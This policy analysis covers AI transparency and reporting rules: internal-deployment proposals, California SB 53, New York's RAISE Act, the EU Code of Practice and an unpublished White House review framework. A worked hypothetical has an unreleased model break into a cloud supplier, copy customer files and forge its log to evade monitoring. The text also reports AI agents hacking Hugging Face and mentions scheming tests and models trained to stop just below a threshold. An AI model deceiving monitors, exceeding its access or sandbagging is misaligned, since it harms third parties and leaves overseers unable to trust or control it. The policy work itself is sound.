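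Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to an extra section in a system card, because much internal work isn't tied to a particular release. They don't settle what counts as a significant change. One candidate, which they take from Maheshwari and colleagues, is any change that invalidates the company's previous safety case. Companies would need to report new kinds of privileged work even if the old safety case still held. If such changes came every few days, staff might rush the reports. The first report would probably cost the most, because the company would have to inventory its internal deployments, but nobody has estimated the cost.

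### An example: the share of computing power

Companies would answer the question about internal inference with a percentage, averaged over the month before publication. For example, a company might use 50 million chip-hours for internal inference in March, including 20 million for models doing privileged tasks. In June, it might use 80 million, including 56 million for those tasks. The share would rise from 40% to 70%, while the computing power used for privileged tasks would grow to 2.8 times its March level.

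Much of the growth comes from an unreleased model that edits training code. AI systems made 1,000 changes to the training pipeline in March, and human experts reviewed 600 of them. In June the systems made 4,000 changes and the experts reviewed 1,000. One plausible division of this information would be:

| Reader | Receives | Can infer | Still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The two percentages, perhaps after a delay, and a general list of tasks | The company relies much more on AI for its research | Whether a new model is responsible, and whether people still check its work |
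| A regulator | Chip-hours, the existence of the unreleased model, and the review rates of 60% and 25% | Unreviewed changes rose from 400 to 3,000 | Whether the figures are true, unless it can examine the company |
| An auditor | The same figures, with the logs behind them and answers from staff | Whether the figures match the logs, and whether the reviews were thorough | Anything that the company kept out of the logs |

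The regulator learns the most important fact from the review rates. The experts did more work in June than in March, but the models' output grew faster. Someone who saw only the computing share rise from 40% to 70% couldn't tell whether to worry, because the share would also rise if the company switched to a model that thinks for longer about each task.

The published share of internal inference used for privileged tasks can fall while the risk grows. If the company also gave AI assistants to its sales and legal staff, internal inference might reach 200 million chip-hours, with 60 million for privileged tasks. The share would drop to 30%, even though the models were doing more research than before.

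The choice of unit also matters, because the proposal lets a company count computing operations, chip-hours or tokens. If a large research model produces 10% of the tokens but needs ten times as much computation per token as the other models, it accounts for about 53% of the computation. A company could honestly report either number. It could also schedule heavy work outside the month that counts. If total use is equal each month, shares of 90%, 90% and 45% average 75% over the quarter, but the company would report 45% if only the last month counts.

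Charnock and colleagues also describe the comparison in two ways. Their list of questions compares internally deployed models with all others, but elsewhere the comparison is with public models. By their definition, a model can be both internally deployed and public. A usable rule would have to sort the computing power by task, use one unit for every company and cover the whole quarter.

### Reports on risk, access and automation

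Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose that a company write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would make the case that the model is safe to use. They designed a single standard for the laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice, so that a company wouldn't have to write three different reports.

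A company's report could generally concentrate on its most capable or most dangerous internal model. This would save effort, and a regulator may learn more from one thorough argument than from fifteen short answers. But companies would be harder to compare, and several ordinary models with wide permissions could receive little attention. Companies would mostly report indicators of insider threats to regulators in confidence. This seems sensible, because an account of how well a company watches its own staff would help a disloyal employee.

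Apollo Research's earlier proposal puts more weight on who may use a model. Stix and colleagues recommend levels of internal access based on need and possibly on security clearance. A company would set up an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise decisions and enforce the rules. Before staff began using a highly advanced system, the company would test it for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company would then prepare a system card for cleared employees and relevant government agencies.

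That card would arrive before the other reports, while the company could still decide not to use the model. The public wouldn't see it. Stix and colleagues worry about a company quietly gathering enough power to disrupt democratic institutions, and a small circle of cleared staff and officials is an imperfect protection against that. Their tiers would make a model harder to misuse but, like the compartments RAND describes, would weaken oversight by employees. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might accept the arrangement in exchange for energy supplies and government help with security.

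The most detailed reporting rules are in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The blueprint is modeled on US rules that require public companies to file quarterly accounts and report major events within days. An AI company would file a confidential report every quarter on how far it had automated its research. If automation changed materially between reports, the company would have to file another within four business days of discovering the change. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a framework from the same group that would give the federal government more information about AI's role in developing new models.

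The blueprint would apply only to companies that had started a training run of at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. An examiner could check its main measures, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI saved, would only supplement these measures.

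A company can have a high review rate and still have poor oversight. Ten reviewers each working 160 hours a month could spend 24 minutes on each of 4,000 changes, but less than a minute on each of 100,000. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore wants companies to report whether people can and do intervene before the company adopts an AI system's work, and whether reviewers have enough time and information to assess it properly.

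| Proposal | When a company reports | Who reads the details | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | Regulators and trusted third parties | A summary, with the company deciding what goes in it |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | When a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use | Regulators | A summary, mostly without insider-threat indicators |
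| Stix and colleagues | Before internal use begins | Cleared staff and government agencies | No report of its own |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change | A federal regulator, and outside examiners if it sends them | Summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, and a yearly report combining all companies |

Only the last of these proposals would take much of the sorting away from companies. A statute would set the broad categories, regulators would write the detailed rules, and the public summaries would cover one category that the group considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. Citizens would still have little say over what the government kept confidential. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that companies publicly share information about the trends and risks of automated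 AI research, and that Congress legislate for transparency.

### Can anyone check the answers?

A company could understate what its internal models can do, and outsiders without access might never know. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report creates a record that regulators can later use against them. Regulators can use the record that way only if someone finds out that the report was false, which is less likely for a model used only inside the company than for a product that millions of people can test.

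Some answers are also easier to check than others. Computing use is recorded in scheduling logs and electricity bills, so a company that reported half its true use would have to falsify several records. Whether staff tried hard to defeat a safeguard is harder to check, because the effort leaves much less evidence. Reports would therefore be more reliable about how much a company uses its models than about how carefully it does so.

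In September 2026 a coalition of groups told Senate leaders in a letter that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The coalition, which included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before internal use. Under the August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, companies would have to keep the records behind their filings, and the regulator could examine them or send an accredited examiner. Knowingly false statements would bring penalties. Voluntary checks are also possible with willing companies. Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its 2026 review.

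The objection is right about reports that nobody can check. It is a weaker argument against having any reports, because examiners need specific claims to test, and employees who know the truth can compare it with the company's account.

### Would the reports speed up a race?

If one company publicly reported a sudden increase in the computing power it devoted to AI research done by AI, its competitors might rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend confidential reporting where a summary could worsen such a race. They consider the overall risk minimal because reporting would also help regulators oversee companies.

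That answer doesn't fully address the objection, since better oversight of each company wouldn't necessarily stop them all from speeding up. How competitors react depends on what they already believe. A company that assumed its rival had automated 80% of its research might relax on learning that the true figure was 40%, while one that had guessed 10% would not. Companies also advertise their progress when it suits them. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed an average fourfold increase in productivity among staff who used Mythos Preview. A reporting rule might replace such selective announcements with less dramatic, more comparable numbers.

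Normalising the figures gives companies little protection, because normalised figures still show the trend, which is what competitors care about. Combining figures from several companies helps only if there are enough companies. If a yearly report gave an average share of 60% for three companies of equal weight, a company with a 40% share could work out that the other two averaged 70%. Because only a handful of companies are large enough to be covered, the regulator would have to publish broad ranges or delay publication. A six-month delay would make the figures much less useful to competitors, but the public would also learn about a rapid speed-up six months late.

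### Would companies stop looking for problems?

The problem that AI 2040 calls "safety theater" could affect these reports too. Charnock and colleagues raise it about governance in particular, where managers might avoid examining their procedures too closely if they expected to have to disclose the results. They propose that outside reviewers keep the findings confidential, which should make companies more willing to cooperate.

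Confidentiality spares companies some embarrassment, but they would still fear enforcement. The August blueprint would ease part of that fear by ruling out penalties for a truthful disclosure alone and by protecting companies that correct their own mistakes in good faith. But a disclosure could still lead to an examination, stricter reporting duties or a finding that the company had broken its own safety framework, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against running an optional test.

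The better protection is to expose which tests a company hasn't run, so that skipping them no longer keeps it out of trouble. One of the fifteen questions is how a company has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and a company that hasn't tried must either admit it or lie. Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further by using government examiners, who could find out that a company had skipped an evaluation.

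A company could still run easy tests. It could truthfully report that it had stress-tested a monitor whether an engineer spent an afternoon or three weeks trying to fool the monitor. An examiner with the test records could tell the difference. In the public summary, the company could state how many hours the work took, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests for biology tests.

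## What California, New York and the European Union publish and keep confidential

For years AI companies decided what to tell the public and their governments. They appear to have been voluntarily disclosing less before most of the new laws applied, judging by falling scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Legislators have since made some disclosures compulsory, and have had to decide which information companies must publish on a website and which they must give only to officials, who keep it confidential.

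California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *California SB 53* (2025), in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act's duties begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

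The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet the safety duties. A company may choose another way, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can demand information, examine models or order recalls from 2 August 2026.

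The two state laws apply to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York adopted this revenue test from California when it amended its law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The amendment also cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large ones.

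### What the public can read

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the company recognises a model that could cause a catastrophe, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using models internally. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

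The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

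New York's requirements are nearly identical to California's, but one difference in wording may matter. California requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, while New York's RAISE Act requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. A regulator could object to a vague framework more easily in New York.

A company could obey both the California and New York laws and still score badly on the Transparency Index, because neither state requires transparency reports to cover the subjects companies disclose least about, such as training data and computing power.

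The duty to follow the framework may have more effect than the duty to publish it, because it turns a company's promises into legal obligations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. But the duty also gives companies a reason to promise less, since it would be hard to show that a company had violated a framework that only described what it "may" do.

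In the European Union, a company that follows the Code of Practice writes a Safety and Security Framework for its work in general and a Model Report for each model it puts on the market. It publishes a summary of each, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The public version of a Model Report includes high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The Code sets no deadline for publishing this version, and a company can skip it for a model that qualifies as no riskier than an existing safe one.

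### What only the authorities receive

Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential incident reports and confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the same kinds of documents, and companies will need that office's agreement to use a different schedule.

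Neither law lists what a summary of internal risk must contain, though the proposals on internal deployment would. A duty to summarise "any" assessment also doesn't by itself require a company to make one. That requirement has to come from the company's framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses the risks of internal use, and the company must follow it.

New York will also collect more information about who owns the companies. A large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years. A privately held company has to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and the companies will pay the office's running costs.

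The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives far more technical detail. Under the Code, a company gives the office its full Framework within five business days of approving it, and the full Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The company may remove passages from the Model Report only if national security law requires it. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately send an interim version explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

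A full Model Report contains, among other things:

- a description of the model's architecture and training, and of how the company decided to proceed;
- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do it.

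The random samples help guard against selective reporting, because officials can see ordinary outputs and not just the ones the company would have picked. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample and for detailed descriptions of the architecture and evaluations. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

These reports would also be a target for theft, because the Code suggests that companies summarise new architectures that materially improve efficiency or capabilities, and those architectures are algorithmic secrets. The AI Office could hold such summaries from several competing companies. It can specify a secure channel for receiving them, but it also has to keep them secure after they arrive.

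The European Union requires a Model Report when a company puts a model on the market, so a model that stays inside the company may never need one. California and New York don't have this gap, and California requires regular filings on internal risk whether or not a model ever goes on sale. The European report on a public model does have to describe that model's role in building and overseeing other models.

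### Redactions, originals and requests for records

A company may redact the documents it publishes under either state law when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

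This is better than a general statement that some passages are missing, because readers can see whether the company removed a paragraph to keep it from attackers or from competitors. But the rule has much less effect on transparency reports than on frameworks. A transparency report only has to summarise the risk assessments, so the company can leave out an awkward detail without redacting anything or having to explain the omission.

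Neither California's law nor New York's requires a company to send the state the unredacted original. California's attorney general might obtain it in an investigation, since the company must keep it for five years. New York's office could get it more easily, because it may adopt rules requiring more reporting, including the submission of frameworks. European officials have the originals from the start, but the public learns less about what is missing, because the Code lets a company remove whatever would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information without marking or justifying the removals.

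Citizens can't use public-records laws to get around these limits. California exempts incident reports, reports on internal use and employees' disclosures from its Public Records Act. The state constitution required the legislature to justify this exemption, and the legislature said that publication could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The exemption covers the whole report, so the state can refuse to release even the harmless parts. New York exempts companies' reports from its own records law. The clause exempting internal-use reports cites section 1421 of the act, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. This looks like an error from copying California's law, but a newspaper seeking the reports could raise it in court.

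In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act protects the confidentiality of what companies send to the AI Office. Anyone refused a document could still invoke Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents. It protects commercial interests unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure, so the requester could argue that such an interest exists for that document.

| | California | New York | European Union |
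|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Begins 1 January 2027 | In force, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Public | Framework, and a transparency report for each release | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries of the Framework and Model Reports, where necessary |
| Authority only | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk | The same | Full Framework and Model Reports, incident reports, further documents on request |
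| Grounds for removing text from public versions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information |
| Who has the originals | The company, for five years | The company, for five years | The AI Office; the company also keeps technical documentation for at least ten years after release |

### One incident under three sets of rules

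Suppose a large company uses an unreleased model, a newer version of one it sells in Europe, to work on its training code. While collecting data for an experiment, the model breaks into a cloud supplier's systems and copies customer files. It then forges its activity log so that the company's monitoring software shows nothing unusual. By noon on Monday 1 March 2027, staff have worked out what happened. Nobody has been physically harmed, but the company concludes that the model's deception has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

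New York's RAISE Act gives a company 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after it determines that one has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days from discovery. Both states ask for the same four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

The Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The first report must cover the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report includes the root cause, the inputs and outputs that led to the breach, and any safeguards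 that failed.

| Who learns | When | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| New York's office | By noon on 4 March | The four basic items |
| EU AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | By 6 March, then at least every four weeks | Harm, victims, sequence of events and response; later the root cause |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | By 16 March | The four basic items |
| Other government bodies | If one of the offices decides to tell them | The report, or part of it |
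| The cloud supplier | No deadline in any of the three | Nothing, unless another law or a contract requires it |
| The public | Probably early 2028 | Anonymised, combined information in the states' annual reports |

The company can tell the public about an incident before the annual report comes out. If it doesn't, the public may not learn much from the report, particularly if there are only one or two incidents to combine. California's office must produce its first report in January 2027 and New York's office must do so a year later. Both must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

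If the model had broken into the supplier but not forged the log, the company would probably have had nothing to report to California or New York. In both states, theft of weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. Otherwise, an incident qualifies only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. At least at first, the company itself judges whether the deception increases the risk that much. The European reporting duty would still apply, because it covers serious cyberattacks whether or not the model deceived anyone.

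The European Code covers incidents throughout a model's life, including development, and counts different versions of a model together. If a company's internal model had no connection to anything the company sold in Europe, the duty to report incidents would be much less clear.

More dangerous incidents have shorter deadlines. If a critical safety incident put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both states would require the company to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. In each case, the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model was involved.

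### Sharing reports between governments

California and New York have different rules for sharing confidential reports with other parts of government. California's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Summaries of internal risk aren't on the list of documents they may pass on. New York's office will be able to send both incident reports and these summaries to other governmental entities at its discretion, and it may consider the risks to trade secrets and security but doesn't have to.

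In the Lawfare article *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes using that discretion to send the reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would suit New York because its AI office is part of its financial regulator. Narayan's main reason is that serious risks can appear before a model is released to the public, when a state with no reporting law of its own would be unlikely to hear about them.

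Sharing would also help the authorities check companies' claims. If a company told New York that a risk was unresolved but told California that it had fixed the problem, officials who saw both summaries could ask why. But sharing would also make the reports harder to protect. New York exempts the reports it shares from its own records law, but it can't exempt them from the records law of the state that receives them. A reporter might be able to obtain a document from one state that another had promised to keep confidential. New York could ask for a written confidentiality agreement first, or send a shorter version to states with weak protections.

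A future federal reporting rule could also leave California with less information. Under SB 53, the state may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident reporting, even if that rule doesn't require reports to California. New York has a similar option, but companies that use it must send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it.

### When an employee knows and the company hasn't reported

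Every reporting deadline depends on the company recognising an incident and admitting it. Employees are a second source of information, and SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish these employees for disclosing that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules, and it may not use a contract to prevent the disclosure. The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate.

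This channel covers more than the incident reports because an employee who found evidence of a catastrophic danger could report it before anything had gone wrong. But fewer people may use it. An engineer outside safety work who noticed the forged log might not qualify, though they could still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law. The special protections also don't cover telling a journalist.

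Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the disclosures and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom the employee accuses. If an employee shows in court that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

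The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's other laws for protection. In Europe, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 directive on protecting whistleblowers. The Code adds few firm requirements. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include annual reminders of the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

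### California's first year

The first large test of SB 53 was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and the law didn't cover it. According to Narayan, most of the OpenAI agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off for a test of their hacking abilities. That is very close to the internal danger the law was meant to reveal, but the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, now says the veto was a mistake.

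The public still found out, because OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a month later the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The announcement shows that voluntary disclosure can work when a law falls short, but this incident had an outside victim that could have spoken up. A company whose model damaged only its own systems could keep quiet much more easily.

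California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since used other powers. His office opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its security and its models' risks, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued in November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes claims that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its conduct is a public nuisance. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on whether the break-in was a critical safety incident. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. Investigators can subpoena records that no company would publish, but they have to know what to look for, and the lawsuit came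 almost four months after OpenAI's announcement.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

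They argue that much depends on how California implements the law, starting with which companies it covers. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027 and every year after. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations could become outdated quickly. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every eight months, the rate RAND cites for 2012 to 2023, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need about an eighth as many in two years. A new company could then build an equally dangerous model without counting as a frontier developer.

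California must also decide how much detail to expect in safety frameworks and how to sort incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a frontier developer and may review those from the public. It could struggle to tell a minor failure from the first sign of a serious one when it has only a short statement. Asking for reports to identify the failed safeguard and include the model's relevant outputs, as the EU does in its final reports, would make sorting easier but give the office more confidential information to protect.

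California's "trust but verify" approach has so far relied more on trust than on verification. Newsom has signed two further laws that could help. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced broader recommendations on 18 November: state safety standards, compulsory independent testing throughout development, wider incident reporting, and power to order an emergency shutdown or limit AI systems that design their own successors. These are still recommendations, so if a company's model repeated the Hugging Face break-in, the company might again not have to report it to California.

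## The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models

California, New York and the European Union keep many company reports confidential, but the rules companies have to follow are public. In August 2026, by contrast, the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, went over it with some of the largest AI companies, and decided not to publish it.

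The framework stems from an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. Trump gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks, one of which was to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

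The other was to design the voluntary framework. A developer can use it to ask whether a model is covered, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early, partly so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licences. It requires the benchmarking process to be kept secret, but not the framework.

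### What the framework covers

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people familiar with the White House's meetings with industry on 4 August. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it applies to closed models, whose weights the public can't download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks.

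During the government's 30 days, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, log in detail who used it, and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

Nolan (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026) points out that the limits on employees would affect internal deployment, which many earlier proposals overlooked. But if a company submits a model only when it is nearly ready for release, its staff may already have used it for weeks, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. The review would then interrupt internal use without having checked whether that use was safe to start.

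Leaving out open models also creates a large gap. It excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, including Alibaba's and DeepSeek's. A check before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A voluntary American review probably wouldn't attract many Chinese developers, but American companies release open models too, and Nolan found that some of these companies didn't know whether they could submit one.

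### Who has read it, and who has asked to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Meta and Nvidia also sent staff to the August meetings, although one of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself. The White House planned to give details only to participating companies, and declined to comment on this for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October it was still unclear whether the framework would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in Lawfare.

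On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and its signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but they asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, which they argued Congress needed to write its own rules.

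Senators had made a similar distinction in an August letter, which asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its process and standards for restricting models, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

The government gave its most detailed answer in a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. Ten days later the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued on 1 September. It narrowed its request later that month, and the two sides reached an agreement, but on 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's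 *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of the withheld records.

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice and communications |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Privileged advice and communications |
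| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. That is a strong claim about a seven-page document that officials had already discussed with several companies. It is also hard to reconcile with *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), which reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework wasn't. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so either the government classified the framework later or that report was wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons as of early November.

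The dates in the index also show that officials were clearing trusted partners more than a month before they finished the framework, so any criteria they used at first can't have come from the final version.

### Secret tests and secret rules

There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. A realistic test of hacking ability may use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or techniques that the NSA uses itself. Publishing it could give criminals working attacks and show foreign spies what the NSA knows. The tasks could also end up in training data, which would spoil the test.

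Publishing the results can be dangerous too. If the government announced that an unreleased model could break into a power company's network without human help, thieves would know which weights to steal, possibly weeks before the developer had finished its safeguards or the power company had repaired its systems.

These arguments are much weaker when applied to the rules. Suppose the benchmark has 50 hacking tasks and a model is covered if it completes 30. An attacker could do a lot with the tasks, but would gain little from knowing that the government reviews models that can break into well-defended networks, that it must reply to a developer within ten days, or that a developer can ask a second official to reconsider.

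Whether to publish the number 30 is a harder question. Knowing it would not teach anyone how to attack a network, but a company could use it to train its model to stop at 29. The government could publish a description of the worrying ability and keep the exact number secret.

| Part of the review | Harm from publishing it | What outsiders lose if it stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and hacking tools | Attackers learn methods; developers can train on the tasks | A way to check whether the test is any good |
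| Detailed results for one model | Thieves and attackers learn what it can do | Evidence of how dangerous it is |
| Exact threshold | Developers can aim just below it | Certainty about which models are covered |
| Kinds of ability that lead to a review | Little | A chance to prepare, or to argue that the list is wrong |
| Deadlines, decision-makers and appeals | Almost none | A way to notice delays and favouritism |
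| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Little, if the partners' names stay secret | A way to tell whether officials chose them fairly |

The framework probably mixes these kinds of information. Its security requirements, for example, might help someone plan the theft of a model under review. That would justify removing those passages, which the coalition was willing to accept. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) makes much the same distinction, arguing that Trump's order provides for a classified benchmark but not a classified framework.

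Few people can find mistakes in a secret test, so the rules around it also need more outside scrutiny. If the NSA tested only hacking, a model that was much better at helping with biological weapons than with cyberattacks might never qualify. Outside experts could point out that gap if they knew which abilities the government tested, even without seeing the questions.

### Preparing for a review and checking its fairness

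A developer that can't read the framework doesn't know what evidence to collect, how to store a model under review or how long to delay a launch. It can ask the government whether its model is covered, but by then it may already have spent money on the model and promised customers a date. The computing threshold in California's and New York's laws is easier to plan for, because a company can calculate before training whether a model will exceed it, but it is a cruder measure of danger. Tech Policy Press points out that developers can keep computing power below a threshold, and that fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can change a model's abilities with little extra computing.

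Most small developers may never need to prepare, since Axios's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. They have more reason to worry about losing customers. A hospital choosing between two models might prefer the one the government has reviewed, even if the review found nothing that would matter to a hospital. Open-model developers could lose business this way, although being left out also spares them a delay of up to 30 days. The coalition also worried that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would help those companies influence regulation in their favour.

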